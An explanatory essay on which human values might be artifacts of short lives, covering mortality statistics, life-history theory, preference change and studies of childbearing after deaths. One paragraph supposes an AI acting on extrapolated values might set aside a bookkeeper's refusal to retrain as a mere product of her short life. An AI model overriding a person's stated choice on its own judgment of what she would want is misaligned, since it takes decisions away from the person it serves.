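# Which human values are artifacts of mortality and short life expectancy

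## Lifespans, death rates and the idea of extrapolating values

People have always lived short lives under a constant risk of death, and some of what they want may reflect that. A mortality artifact is a value or preference that people hold only because lives are short or death is likely, and that would change if people lived longer or were less likely to die. Candidates include impatience, willingness to take risks, the age at which people have children, whom they choose to spend time with, a sense of urgency, and the search for meaning. The evidence comes from demography, evolutionary biology, economics, psychology and philosophy.

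A 41-year-old bookkeeper is considering spending ten years learning to make violins. At current American death rates, she has about 40 years left on average. If the training itself is worth nothing to her, she would be trading 40 years of bookkeeping for 30 years of violin making, so she gains only if a year of violin making is worth at least a third more to her than a year of bookkeeping. If she had 2,000 years left, she would lose the same ten years to training, but a year of violin making would need to be worth only about half a percent more.

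A longer life does not determine her answer, though. With 2,000 years ahead of her, she has less reason to start this spring, and she could put the training off for a century and lose little. Or she may love violins enough to start this spring however long she has to live. Only the part of her answer that depends on having little time would count as a mortality artifact.

### Hazard rate and life expectancy

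Her 40 years are an average that demographers calculate from a more basic quantity, the hazard rate. This is the chance of dying in the next short interval, given survival so far, and is usually stated per year. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives an American's chance of dying within the year as about 0.0005, or one in 2,000, at age 17, 0.0022 at 40 and 0.0053 at 54.

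Life expectancy is the average number of years remaining to people who have reached a given age. To calculate it at birth, statisticians apply one year's death rates, age by age, to 100,000 imaginary newborns, then divide the total years the group lives by 100,000. American life expectancy at birth was 79.0 years in 2024. But a baby born that year will face the death rates of 2064, not those of 2024, at age 40. American death rates fell in every age group in 2025 (Tsai 2026, *Provisional Data*), and if they keep falling, babies born in 2024 will live longer than 79.0 years on average.

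The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard never changes with age. Call the constant hazard *h*. The share of a group still alive after *t* years is then

S(t) = e^(−ht)

The mean remaining life is 1/*h*, and the median, the time by which half the group has died, is ln 2/*h*, or about 0.693/*h*. For *h* = 0.0005, the risk of the American 17-year-old, the mean is 2,000 years and the median about 1,390. The mean is larger because a minority live for an extremely long time; about 37% of the group pass 2,000 years and 0.7% pass 10,000. Because the hazard is constant, someone who has already lived 1,500 years still has 2,000 to go on average. Such a person could die tomorrow but would never be near the end of life in the way that a 90-year-old is.

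Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), in *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, ran this calculation on Swiss data. When they held the death rate of 30-year-olds fixed for life, the median lifespan was 1,759 years. With the rate of 8-year-olds it was 10,395 years, and with that of 110-year-olds it was one year. A life of 2,000 years would therefore require people to stop ageing, but no more protection from car crashes or infections than a healthy young adult in a rich country already has. Efimov and colleagues also modelled a population in which medicine had cured every cause of ageing except somatic mutations, the errors that build up in the DNA of body cells, and the median fell to between 146 and 194 years. That range is rough because it depends on estimates of how many cells an organ can lose before it fails. Still, some biologists can derive a lifespan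 of 150 years from a model, whereas 2,000 years is best treated as a thought experiment.

### The Gompertz-Makeham law

Real hazards rise steeply through adult life. The usual description is the Gompertz-Makeham law, which adds a constant risk to a risk that grows exponentially with age:

μ(x) = γ + αe^(βx)

Here μ(x) is the hazard rate at age *x*. The constant γ stands for dangers that do not depend on age, α sets the level of the part that does, and β sets how fast that part grows. Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary who wanted to price annuities better, published the exponential part in 1825. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, points out that Gompertz already suspected two causes of death, chance and deterioration, although the constant term is usually named after William Makeham, who added it later. The law describes only adults. Infants die at much higher rates than the formula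 predicts, and the rise in death rates may level off at the highest ages.

*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the exponential part of the formula to data on American men in 2010–2019, with α at about 0.000058 and β at about 0.085. These values give a yearly risk of death of 0.17% at age 40, 0.95% at 60 and 5.2% at 80. The risk doubles about every eight years (ln 2/β).

That doubling limits what ordinary medical progress can do. A treatment that halved the risk of death at every age would give a man of 40 the risks of a man of 32, and he would gain seven or eight years. To add centuries, medicine would have to slow the rise in death rates with age, which has not happened so far. Kirkwood reviews comparisons of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates, in which the death rates of the young differed enormously while the doubling time after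 40 stayed near eight years. Australian prisoners in Japanese camps in 1945 had far higher death rates than civilians at home, but the two sets of rates rose with age in parallel. Some evidence suggests that β varies with conditions early in life, but it points to a steeper rise in generations that lost fewer children. Every population whose life expectancy has gone up has therefore gone on ageing much as before, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence of how people would behave without ageing.

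Many biologists call γ extrinsic mortality. In a looser sense, which Hill (2024) uses in *Anthropological and Evolutionary Demography*, the term means deaths that an individual cannot avoid with any reasonable effort. The two senses do not always cover the same deaths. An incurable disease of old age is unavoidable but becomes more common with age, while violence can kill at any age but people can take steps to avoid it.

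### Death rates among hunter-gatherers, around 1800 and today

Humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their existence. Nobody recorded deaths then, so demographers rely on the few groups of foragers that anthropologists studied closely before modern medicine reached them. *Human mortality improvement in evolutionary context* (Burger, Baudisch and Vaupel, 2012) puts the average life expectancy at birth in these groups at 31 years, with a range from 21 to 37. *Mortality, Senescence, and Life Span* (Gurven and Gomes) gives death rates by age for the same groups. *Abridged Life Tables for Finland 1751-1880* (Turpeinen and Kannisto, 1997) sets out one of the fuller records for preindustrial Europe.

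| | Hunter-gatherers | Finnish men, 1751–1800 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 31 years | 35 years | 79 years |
| Deaths in the first year of life | 27% | 23% | 0.6% |
| Share who reach age 15 | 57% | 59% | 99% |
| Yearly chance of death at about 20 | 1–1.5% | 0.75% | 0.07% |
| Yearly chance of death at about 40 | 2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Further years expected at 40 | 23–26 | 25 | 41 |
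| Source | Burger and colleagues; Gurven and Gomes | Turpeinen and Kannisto | Arias and colleagues |

Life expectancy in Sweden was much like Finland's. Burger and colleagues put it at 32 years in 1800, 52 in 1900 and 82 by 2012. The 1800 figure reflects a single bad year. Project Runeberg's *Sweden*, a digitised statistical handbook, gives 35.2 years for 1755–1775 and 41.4 for 1816–1840. INED's *All countries* reproduces a United Nations projection of 73.8 years for the world in 2026, with 64.4 in Africa and 79.6 in Europe.

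Finland had a life expectancy of 35, but relatively few Finns died at around that age. Of every 100 boys, 34 died before their fifth birthday, at an average age of about one, and the other 66 lived to 53 on average. Averaging the two groups together gives 35. Childhood deaths distort the average just as much among foragers. Gurven reports in *Life History* that the most common age of death for foragers who survive childhood is about 72, and in *Long Lives Helped Early Humans Thrive* (2025) that every group with reliable records of age includes people in their sixties, seventies and eighties.

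Child deaths explain most of the gap in life expectancy, but not all of it. A newborn Finnish boy could expect to live 41 fewer years than an American boy born in 2024, and at 20 the gap was still 18 years. The table shows why. A 20-year-old Finn had about ten times the modern risk of dying within the year, and a forager of that age had more than ten times the modern risk. For the study of values, these adult rates matter more than life expectancy at birth, because someone deciding whether to learn a craft or have a child has already survived infancy. A 20-year-old forager faced a considerable risk of death every year, but could also see grandparents who had survived it.

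Twentieth-century foragers may not represent those of the distant past well. Most of the groups in the record were growing, on average by about 1% a year, and Gurven and Gomes note that this cannot have gone on for long. (A band of 1,000 people growing at that rate would outnumber today's world population in about 1,600 years.) Either people in the past died at higher rates or had fewer children, or long periods of growth ended in collapses. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* supports the explanation that death rates were higher. The Hiwi of Venezuela lost many adults to violence, and the study suggests that their death rates may be closer to those of the Paleolithic than the lower rates in better-known studies. If so, the 1–1.5% in the table is too low for young adults over much of prehistory.

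The speed of the change is less open to dispute. Most of the fall in death rates has come since 1900, within about four of the roughly 8,000 human generations that Burger and colleagues count. A Japanese person of 72 now has the same chance of dying within the year as a hunter-gatherer of 30. Better food, sanitation and medicine caused the fall, and genetic change contributed little or nothing. Natural selection has had almost no time to alter inherited tastes in four generations, so if high death rates shaped any of them, people today still have tastes suited to the old rates.

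### From death rates to values

Life-history theory and economics both have tools for connecting death rates with what people want. Life-history theory is the branch of evolutionary biology that explains how organisms divide time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. An animal that uses energy to grow a larger body has less for offspring this year, and the growth is wasted if a predator kills the animal before it can reproduce. Hill compares the animal to a factory owner who must choose between expanding the plant and taking profits now, knowing that a disaster could destroy it. Economists describe a similar choice with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a delayed reward loses value for the person choosing, whatever the reason. At a discount rate of 3%, a reward of 100 that arrives in a year is worth about 97 today. If risk of death were the only reason for discounting,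 the discount rate would equal the hazard rate. A ten-year wait would then reduce a reward's value by about 14% for a young forager with a hazard rate of 1.5% a year, and by about 0.5% for someone with a hazard rate of 0.05% a year. Pure time preference is the impatience that remains after accounting for risk of death, other risks and changing circumstances.

AI researchers have a practical interest in how lifespan shapes values. Nobody can write down a complete list of what people value, and people's requests often rest on mistakes or haste. Some proposals would therefore have an AI act on extrapolated values, meaning what people would want under better conditions, such as having more knowledge and more time to reflect. It is unclear whether those conditions should include a longer life. If they do, an AI acting for the bookkeeper might attribute her refusal to retrain to having only 40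 years left, and set it aside. Otherwise, it would respect the refusal. The question may also stop being hypothetical, because AI-driven medicine might lengthen lives. An AI that learned its aims from people with 40 years left could then end up working for the same people when they have 100 years left.

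## What it means for a value to depend on mortality

A value is a mortality artifact if the person who holds it would give it up if she had a longer life and her other circumstances stayed the same. For example, a bookkeeper's refusal to retrain for a manual trade is a mortality artifact only if she would agree to retrain with 2,000 years left to live. She might still refuse, perhaps because she dislikes working with her hands.

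### Keeping everything else the same

The difficulty is that money, health and family all change with the length of a life. Say the bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year and never retires. If her yearly pay stays the same, living 2,000 working years instead of 40 raises her lifetime earnings from $2 million to $100 million. If her lifetime earnings stay at $2 million, she has to live on $1,000 a year. Either change could affect her willingness to retrain, whatever she thought about death. She might also spend the extra centuries in good health or in a nursing home, and have one child or twenty.

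How a longer life would change someone's values depends partly on whether other people live longer too. If only one person lived for centuries, she would outlive everyone she knew, and she might avoid close friendships to spare herself the grief. If everyone did, she could keep the same friends all that time.

Even a carefully designed experiment in Malawi had this problem. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2024) studied rural adults aged 45 and over in a country where HIV is common. In 2017 they showed a random group three videos about why Malawians now live longer, and told them the survival chances of people their age and sex. A year later, by the researchers' estimates, 36.1% of this group had gone without sex for twelve months, compared with 33.3% of a control group. The share who had several partners and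 did not use condoms was 6.4% in the group shown the videos and 7.6% in the control group.

The participants' estimates of their own survival had not changed either two weeks or a year after the videos, so their greater caution does not show that people take fewer risks when they expect to live longer. They had raised their estimates for other people, including people with HIV, and they now thought that anyone with several partners was more likely to catch the virus. Ciancio and colleagues conclude that participants became more careful mainly because they believed that more of their potential partners had HIV.

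### Changed plans and changed values

A 60-year-old man with a heart condition expects to live for ten more years. He has $200,000 in savings, will earn $40,000 a year until he retires at 65, and wants to spend the same amount every year until he dies. Ignoring interest, he has $400,000 to spread over ten years, or $40,000 a year, so he spends all his pay and saves nothing. Then his cardiologist tells him to expect twenty years. The same $400,000 has to last twice as long, so he cuts his spending to $20,000 a year and saves half his pay. He still wants to spend evenly, so that wish is not a mortality artifact. His earlier decision to save nothing was one, because he made it only in the belief that he would die soon.

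The result depends on whether he can work during the extra years. If he could work through all ten, he would have $800,000 to spread over twenty years, and he would again save nothing. People save for retirement to cover years without pay, so a longer life gives them reason to save more only if it adds such years.

Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* separates plans from values with the example of a diner who wants sushi, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. The diner still ranks fresh sushi first, no sushi second and old sushi last, and only the belief about the fish has changed. By contrast, someone who tires of a favourite mustard and comes to prefer another brand has changed tastes. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* covers the same range more formally. In its first model, preferences change only because people get new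 information. In the second, their prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can their fundamental desires. The first model is enough to explain the man with the heart condition. Explaining a patient who took up birdwatching after a terminal diagnosis, and loved it just as much after learning that the diagnosis was wrong, would take the third.

Lang and van der Torre add that the answer depends partly on how finely one describes the options. The diner's preference has reversed if the only options are eating and not eating, but it has stayed the same if the description includes the freshness of the fish. With enough detail, almost any change can look like a new plan for an old goal. The mustard eater, for example, may always have wanted variety. A practical check is to meet the supposed goal in another way. If the man stopped saving once his employer offered him a pension that would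 cover all his spending after 65, saving was only a plan. If he kept saving, he had some other reason to save, or he valued saving for its own sake.

### Four kinds of dependence

Mortality can affect what people want through their beliefs, their upbringing or their genes, and some values may themselves refer to death. The division below is a provisional way to sort the evidence, not a standard classification.

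| Kind | How the value depends on mortality | When it would change if lives became longer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-dependent | The person thinks that little time is left | When the person learns otherwise and believes it |
| Developmentally set | Danger or early deaths in childhood shaped it | In the next generation, who grow up under the new conditions |
| Inherited | Natural selection favoured it when death rates were high | When selection or deliberate alteration removes it |
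| Constitutive | It makes no sense without death | When people no longer die |

Preferences that depend on beliefs about survival can change within a day, but those beliefs often lag far behind death rates. In Malawi, AIDS reduced a 35-year-old man's chance of surviving another five years from 95% around 1985 to below 86% in 2002. That chance recovered to 96% by 2017, but older adults became more pessimistic about their own survival until about 2013. Between 2006 and 2018, they put their chance of living another five years at 46–58% on average, when life tables implied 83–87%. People with such beliefs would keep acting as if they were likely to die soon for years after death rates had fallen.

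The clearest examples of developmentally set traits come from short-lived animals. When a pregnant field cricket meets a predatory spider, her offspring develop defences that help them survive near such spiders. According to *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, this works because the mother has seen the spider herself and her young face the same threat a few days later in the same place. A human childhood lasts many years, so conditions may have changed by the time the child is an adult. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* (Frankenhuis, Nettle and Dall, 2019) points out that early adjustment can help where the signs of danger are reliable and conditions persist, but that few researchers have measured whether this is true of real environments.

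If dangerous childhoods shape human values, a population that stopped ageing would lose those values very slowly. New children would grow up with different values, but the older generations would still be alive. At the death rate of an American 17-year-old, half the people raised under dangerous conditions would be alive 1,390 years later.

Values set during a person's development are easy to confuse with inherited ones, but evidence that high death rates favour some trait in a species is not evidence that a child who sees many deaths will acquire it. *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* (Nettle and Frankenhuis, 2020) describes how psychologists came to assume that a dangerous childhood changes a person in the same direction as a dangerous environment changes a population over many generations. Tanning makes this assumption plausible, because it does to skin colour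 in weeks roughly what selection does over millennia. But the few mathematical models of the question show that the two effects can differ.

Selection also works slowly. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* uses polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes on a trait, for 33 traits in 409,629 people in Britain. Over 30 years of births, several average scores moved by about 5% of a standard deviation. At that rate, an average would take about 600 years to move by one standard deviation. Emigration or the make-up of the sample may explain some of the movement.

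Behaviour can change much faster than genes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet women in Europe and the United States were having their first children much later by the end of the twentieth century. An inherited taste might likewise survive for centuries among people who seldom acted on it.

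A test that only lengthens life works poorly for constitutive values. For example, a woman's wish to leave her house to her daughter in her will requires her own death. If she had 2,000 years ahead of her, she would still expect to die, so the wish would still make sense. It would lose its point only if she could never die. Philosophers disagree about whether courage, urgency or a meaningful life also require death.

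### Causes and justifications

Mortality can cause a value without justifying it, and the same is true of anything else that shapes values. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses at why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Human ancestors had to work out who was a friend and who might betray them, and the easiest way to predict another brain was to use their own as a model. As a result, imagining someone else's pain hurt a little. On this account, tribal politics helped cause sympathy, but people don't comfort a hurt child to keep track of rivals. The essay also partly credits Christianity with ending most slavery, because it taught that all people have equal standing before God, but many people who reject that teaching still oppose slavery.

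People can also justify a value by pointing to death when death did little to cause it. A woman whose parents taught her to hate wasting time might say that life is too short for long meetings. If she had 2,000 years left, her argument would be much weaker, but she would probably hate long meetings just as much. If so, her dislike is not an artifact of mortality.

When a preference depends on beliefs, what causes it usually also justifies it. The cardiologist's news leads the man to save and gives him a good reason to. This is less likely when a preference is inherited or set during development. If someone is impatient because her ancestors died young, she can feel impatient without thinking about death, and news of a longer life might not change the feeling. Whether such an origin counts against a value is a separate question.

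### Heights, children, fame and promises

Fear of heights protects people from fatal falls, but human babies do not start out with it. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments with the visual cliff, a glass-topped table with an apparent four-foot drop beneath one side. Babies can perceive depth months before they fear it. When they first crawl, they go straight across the deep side if their mothers call, and they start to avoid it only later. Mothers report the same change at home within two to four weeks after their babies start crawling. In contrast, *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, a study of male mice, treats the fear as innate.

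Past falls explain little or none of this. Anderson and colleagues favour the explanation that crawling makes babies better at sensing their own movement from the way the scene flows past. On this account, a drop disturbs that sense and so begins to feel dizzying. The fear therefore needs early experience, but not experience of danger, and a baby in a world where falls killed nobody would presumably crawl and become afraid in the same way. Although the fear develops after birth, it depends on mortality through inheritance. It would still have a point in a longer life, because someone with 2,000 years left has more to lose by falling off a roof.

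The capacity for parental love is plausibly inherited, but how soon parents become attached to a baby may depend on whether they expect it to live. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes argued that it does, based on fieldwork in a shantytown in Northeast Brazil. Her original study, *Infant mortality and infant care* (1984), used the reproductive histories of 72 residents to argue that poverty pushed mothers into forms of care that put the weakest babies at a disadvantage. *Mother love* (1994) adds that mothers who expected many of their children to die held back their attachment at first, comparing infants to little birds that might fly off at any moment. But when a sickly baby unexpectedly rallied, its mother could come to love it deeply and permanently. On this reading, mothers were capable of this love from the start, and their beliefs about the baby's survival determined when it began.

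Nations, Corlis and Feitosa (2015), in *Cumbered Cries*, reject the charge that mothers contributed to deaths by withholding resources from children they favoured less. They analysed 316 interviews about childhood deaths in the region and attribute the mothers' behaviour to their circumstances. Scheper-Hughes herself observed that mothers believed their tears could wet a dead baby's wings and stop it flying to heaven, so a mother who did not cry may still have been grieving. Hunger and dirty water accompanied the deaths, so the case cannot show how mothers who were just as poor would behave if fewer children died.

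The wish to be remembered after death looks constitutive, since only someone who dies can have it fulfilled. But a novelist who says she wants to be remembered may mean she wants strangers to keep reading her books. She could want that however long she lived, and after 500 years she might worry that readers had forgotten her early work. If she does mean being remembered after death, her wish can still be partly belief-dependent, since a bad prognosis might make her hurry to finish her memoirs and a better one might let her put them off.

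Promises to the dying depend on death in a different way. Suppose a man promises his dying sister that he will publish her poems. If nobody died, he would have no occasion to make such a promise, but he could care just as much about keeping his word. Once his sister dies, though, she can no longer release him from the promise. If he feels more strongly bound for that reason, the extra weight is constitutive, and it would disappear in a world where he could always ask her.

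## Whether danger makes people live faster: life-history theory and childbearing

Young foragers died at much higher rates than young adults do today. That danger may have made people eager to have children early, and the eagerness may have persisted as death rates fell. Biologists call early and frequent reproduction with little investment in each offspring a fast life history, and the reverse a slow one. If high death rates gave humans a faster life history than they would otherwise have, part of what people want from parenthood, such as a first child by 30, could be a mortality artifact.

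The idea goes back to George Williams, an evolutionary biologist who predicted in 1957 that species with higher adult death rates would age faster. A gene might, for example, make a woman more fertile at 20 but give her heart disease at 60. Where few women reach 60, the gene does little harm, so it spreads, and the species comes to age faster. Other biologists applied the same reasoning to childbearing and concluded that an animal likely to die soon should breed soon. In *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) report that some tests support Williams's prediction and others contradict it. They trace much of the dispute to what modellers assume about how populations stop growing.

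### The best age to start

The usual starting point is the Euler-Lotka equation, which links births and deaths at each age to the growth of a population:

1 = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x)

The sum runs over all ages *x*. l(x) is the chance of surviving to age *x*, m(x) is the number of daughters a mother has per year at that age, and *r* is the yearly growth rate of a population in which everyone follows the same schedule. The factor e^(−rx) makes later births count for less, because a child born into a larger population is a smaller share of it. As long as nothing limits the population, natural selection favours the schedule with the highest *r*.

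Suppose that a girl grows until age *a* and then has m(a) daughters a year until she dies. The longer she grows, the more fertile she becomes, so m(a) rises with *a*. Children die at a constant rate *j* and adults at a constant rate *d*. With time treated as continuous, the equation becomes

1 = m(a) e^(−(r + j)a) / (r + d)

At the best starting age, a small delay neither raises nor lowers *r*. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to *a* then gives

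m′(a) / m(a) = r + j

The left side is the percentage by which one more year of growth would raise her yearly number of daughters. She does best to wait while that gain exceeds the population's growth rate plus the death rate of the young. Suppose another year of growth adds 6% at age 16, 5% at 17, and one percentage point less each year after that. If the population grows by 1% a year and 2% of the young die each year, the threshold is 3%, and she does best to start having children at 19.

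### Danger that strikes every age

Now suppose an unavoidable danger kills an extra 1% of people a year at every age. The death rate of the young rises from 2% to 3%, which by itself would make 18 the best age to start having children. But the extra deaths also slow the population's growth from 1% a year to zero, so the threshold is still 3% and the best age is still 19.

Danger makes a woman less likely to live long enough to have a late child, but it also slows the population's growth, so waiting reduces that child's share of the population by less. Dańko and colleagues explain that these two effects cancel exactly. An extra death rate τ at all ages multiplies the term for each age *x* in the Euler-Lotka sum by e^(−τx), which has the same form as e^(−rx), so every term returns to its old value if the growth rate *r* falls by τ. The same cancellation applies to genes that affect ageing.

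Danger of this kind, extrinsic mortality in the strict sense, therefore has no direct effect on selection. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown conclude in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams’ ‘Extrinsic Mortality’ Hypothesis* that Williams's argument was wrong. André and Rousset (2020) agree in *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?* that having less time to bear children in a dangerous world does not itself favour starting early. They find that danger can still affect selection indirectly, by changing how much individuals have to compete.

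### How crowding changes the result

A growing population eventually runs short of food or land, and the effect of danger then depends on who dies of the shortage. If crowding raises the death rate equally at all ages, the cancellation still holds. The new danger thins the population, so crowding kills correspondingly fewer people of every age, and the best age to start having children stays at 19.

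Suppose instead that crowding kills only newborns. The population has stopped growing, so *r* is zero, and 3% of older children die each year, which again makes 19 the best age to start having children. When the new danger arrives, more newborns survive because they have fewer competitors. But this helps the babies of early and late starters equally, while a girl who is still growing now faces a death rate of 4% a year, which reduced crowding does not lower. The best age to start therefore falls to 18, as Williams's followers would expect.

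Crowding that kills established adults, perhaps because they fight over territory, can produce the opposite result. Say each woman has one daughter every ten years and half of the daughters reach adulthood. Each year five women come of age for every 100 already there, so in a steady population 5% of adult women must die each year, and adult life lasts 20 years on average. An extra death rate of 1% over a 20-year childhood cuts the share who survive it from 50% to 41%. Now only about four women come of age per 100. The population shrinks until crowding has eased enough for the adult death rate to fall to about 4% as well, and adult life lengthens to 24 years. The world has become more dangerous, yet adults live longer than before, and selection favours bodies that last. (Growing girls get no relief here either, so in this simple model they should still start a little earlier. It is adult life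 that slows down.)

In *Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (2023), De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko compared ten ways crowding might limit a population. High extrinsic mortality favoured fast lives where crowding reduced births or made it harder for the young to establish themselves, and slow lives where crowding killed older individuals.

Which case fits human prehistory is uncertain. Ellis and Kramer (2025), in *The two-tiered life history model*, point out that in small-scale societies more children die where people live more densely, which would favour Williams's pattern. But past populations may instead have grown for long periods and then collapsed. Dańko and colleagues consider the growth rate a reasonable measure of success for such populations, in which case the cancellation applies. Selection would still have favoured early childbearing, but only because early births count for more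 while a population is growing. An inherited preference for having children young would then have little to do with high death rates.

### From many generations to one life

The mathematics so far concerns genes that spread over many generations. It does not show that a girl who grows up among early deaths will have children sooner, as many psychologists assume. In 2020, the biologists Stearns and Rodrigues objected that psychologists had inferred this from life-history theory without ever deriving it. Ellis, Reid and Kramer concede the point in *Two tiers, not one*, a long review of the human evidence, but defend the claim on that evidence.

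Borgstede pressed the objection in a commentary on the review. Ellis and Kramer reply that selection can only act on differences that development has already produced, so individual adjustment and evolution will tend to go in the same direction. Their argument explains how a flexible response could appear first and genetic change could follow, but it does not show that humans have such a response to death. They accept that researchers must test for it case by case.

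A comparison of 22 small-scale societies shows how hard it is to tell an individual response to danger from the effect of natural selection. After allowing for body size, girls had their first period and their first child about a year earlier for every 10% drop in the share of children surviving to 15. Ellis and colleagues accept that natural selection could explain this. The Savanna Pumé and River Pumé of Venezuela come from the same genetic population. The Savanna Pumé are thinner and lose more infants, yet women in both groups start having children at similar ages.

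### Hunger and signs of death

Ellis and colleagues use extrinsic mortality loosely, to mean deaths that people cannot reasonably prevent. This matters because the cancellation applies only to danger that no effort can reduce. Where malaria is everywhere, a mother who boils her water may save a child from diarrhoea and then lose the child to malaria. If care adds little to a child's chance of survival, having more children and investing less in each can leave parents with more surviving children.

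Their model separates two ways in which a harsh environment affects people. Hunger and illness delay puberty and reduce fertility directly, through hormones and the immune system. Signs that other people are dying, such as frequent funerals or a murder nearby, affect people's decisions. People who notice these signs tend to want more children, start having them sooner and use less contraception. A woman is therefore less likely to have a baby if she has malaria, but more likely to if her neighbours lose children to it.

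If the model is right, girls in poor and dangerous places should reach puberty late but have children early. Long-running studies in South Africa, the Philippines, Brazil and Peru found this combination. A comparison of 89 countries found that where life expectancy was lower, girls had their first period later but women had more children and had them younger. In their commentary, Kuzawa, Rosenbaum and Gettler proposed a simpler explanation, that food supply controls growth and puberty but not adult childbearing. Ellis and Kramer answered that this could explain why nearby deaths and hunger have different effects, but not why those effects are opposite.

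The effect of child deaths has the broadest support. In data from 12,151 villages in 46 poorer countries, women had more children where more firstborns died, after allowing for education and income. Another study followed changes over time in 24,769 communities in 44 countries and found that higher infant mortality raised birth rates, while higher population density and better living standards lowered them. The effect seems to have a limit, however. In a rural community in Dominica, women had children earlier in periods of moderately high infant mortality, but not in the worst periods, such as 1950, when 72% of infants died.

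### Disasters, wars and dead siblings

Places where many children die also differ from others in many other ways, so natural experiments are better evidence than simple comparisons between places. Ellis and colleagues looked for sudden local disasters in poorer countries where researchers had measured births before and after, both in the communities that were hit and in neighbouring ones that escaped or suffered less. Subtracting the change in births among the neighbours removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a national fall in birth rates. Five disasters met these conditions: Hurricane Mitch in Nicaragua in 1998, the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, and earthquakes in Gujarat in 2001, Pakistan in 2005 and Haiti in 2010.

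After all five disasters, births or pregnancies rose more in the affected areas than elsewhere, even though children there grew less well. Ellis and colleagues report the direction of these changes but not their size. The studies of the tsunami and the Pakistani earthquake also looked at parents' motives. Some of the extra births replaced children who had died, and others seem to have come from parents who wanted more children in case others died later.

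The review leaves out slow disasters such as drought. Births fell after several African droughts and after the Irish crop failures of the 1840s, and they may fall on average across disasters of all kinds. Ellis and colleagues plausibly attribute these falls to hunger, but that explanation makes the model hard to refute, because one half of it can account for a rise in births and the other half for a fall.

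Births usually fall when war breaks out, but in poor countries long and intense wars are associated with higher birth rates. Girls in sub-Saharan Africa who lived through war before the age of ten later had an average of 0.26 more children than girls who did not, after adjusting for social and economic differences. The closest comparison is between sisters in Finland during the Second World War, whose families had fled one region. Some of these young women volunteered for a women's paramilitary organisation, where they helped in military hospitals and prepared the bodies of dead soldiers. They had their first child younger, left shorter gaps between births and had more children than their sisters who did not volunteer. Comparing sisters helps account for family background, but the women chose whether to volunteer, and bolder women might have married sooner anyway.

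Older records make it less clear that people respond to deaths they have witnessed. Störmer and Lummaa (2014), in *Increased Mortality Exposure within the Family Rather than Individual Mortality Experiences*, used church records and tax rolls from parts of Germany, Finland and Québec between the 17th and 19th centuries. People who lost a sibling before turning 15 tended to marry and have children earlier. In Québec, men who had lost a sibling married at 26.9 on average, compared with 28.3 for other men. Among women, the gap was little more than a month.

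Ellis and colleagues cite this study as evidence that children respond to deaths around them. But when Störmer and Lummaa compared siblings, those who had experienced more deaths did not start having children any sooner. The difference between families therefore came from something their members shared, such as poverty, genes or mourning. Genes are an unlikely explanation, at least in Finland, where they accounted for only about 5% of the variation in women's age at first birth, according to Ellis and Kramer.

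### Whose deaths matter

Most of this evidence concerns child deaths, whereas a much longer life would mean fewer adult deaths. Ellis and colleagues tentatively suggested that child deaths lead people to have more children, and that deaths of adults in their prime lead people to start having children sooner. *Child versus adult probabilities of death and their effects* (Pepper, 2025), a commentary on the review, tested this on 32 years of data from 204 countries and territories and found partial support. According to the authors' reply, child mortality was more closely related to the total number of children, as they had expected. The death rate of adult women was not related to either the number of children or early childbearing, even after allowing for malnutrition.

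Ellis and Kramer respond that three earlier studies found large effects of adult deaths after controlling for child deaths. They admit that those studies differ on which kind of death affects when people have children and which affects how many they have. Nobody can yet say with confidence that people have children later because adults around them live longer.

Volk, the review's sharpest critic, asked whether people speed up childbearing when the risk of death is high, or only slow it down when more children survive and each costs more to raise. Ellis and Kramer say that both happen, and cite family records from the Netherlands, Sweden and Spain in which parents whose children survived spaced out later births and parents who lost children had later births closer together. Either way, family size depends partly on how many children die. But if people slow down mainly because children cost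 more to raise, longer lives would change family size only by changing that cost.

Over two years, Smith-Greenaway and her colleagues repeatedly asked women in Malawi how many funerals they had attended in the past month. The average was about one. Women who attended more were more likely to become pregnant, and the link was especially strong for unintended pregnancies. Smith-Greenaway suggests that grief makes it harder to avoid pregnancy. This problem bears more directly on values, because the extra births would then be weak evidence of what the women wanted. Ellis and Kramer reply that grief is unlikely to explain effects that appear years after a childhood war, or effects of deaths among people the women barely knew. They also point to studies in which people who saw more deaths said they wanted more children.

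In *Death and the time of your life*, Pepper and Nettle (2013) surveyed 600 North Americans online. They asked how many people respondents knew who had died in the past five years, and how many of those they had felt very close to. Among respondents without children, each close bereavement was associated with wanting a first child about five and a half months (0.46 years) earlier. The total number of deaths made no difference. People with more close bereavements also preferred smaller sums of money sooner rather than larger sums later.

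The differences in actual births were larger. At any given age, people with three or four close bereavements were 2.5 times as likely to have a first child as people with none, and those with five or more were 5.4 times as likely. But only 123 respondents were parents, and many of them may have had their children before the deaths, in which case the deaths could not have been the cause. The result for ideal ages avoids that problem, but it is weak, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.89 years. Neither result shows that bereavement caused the difference.

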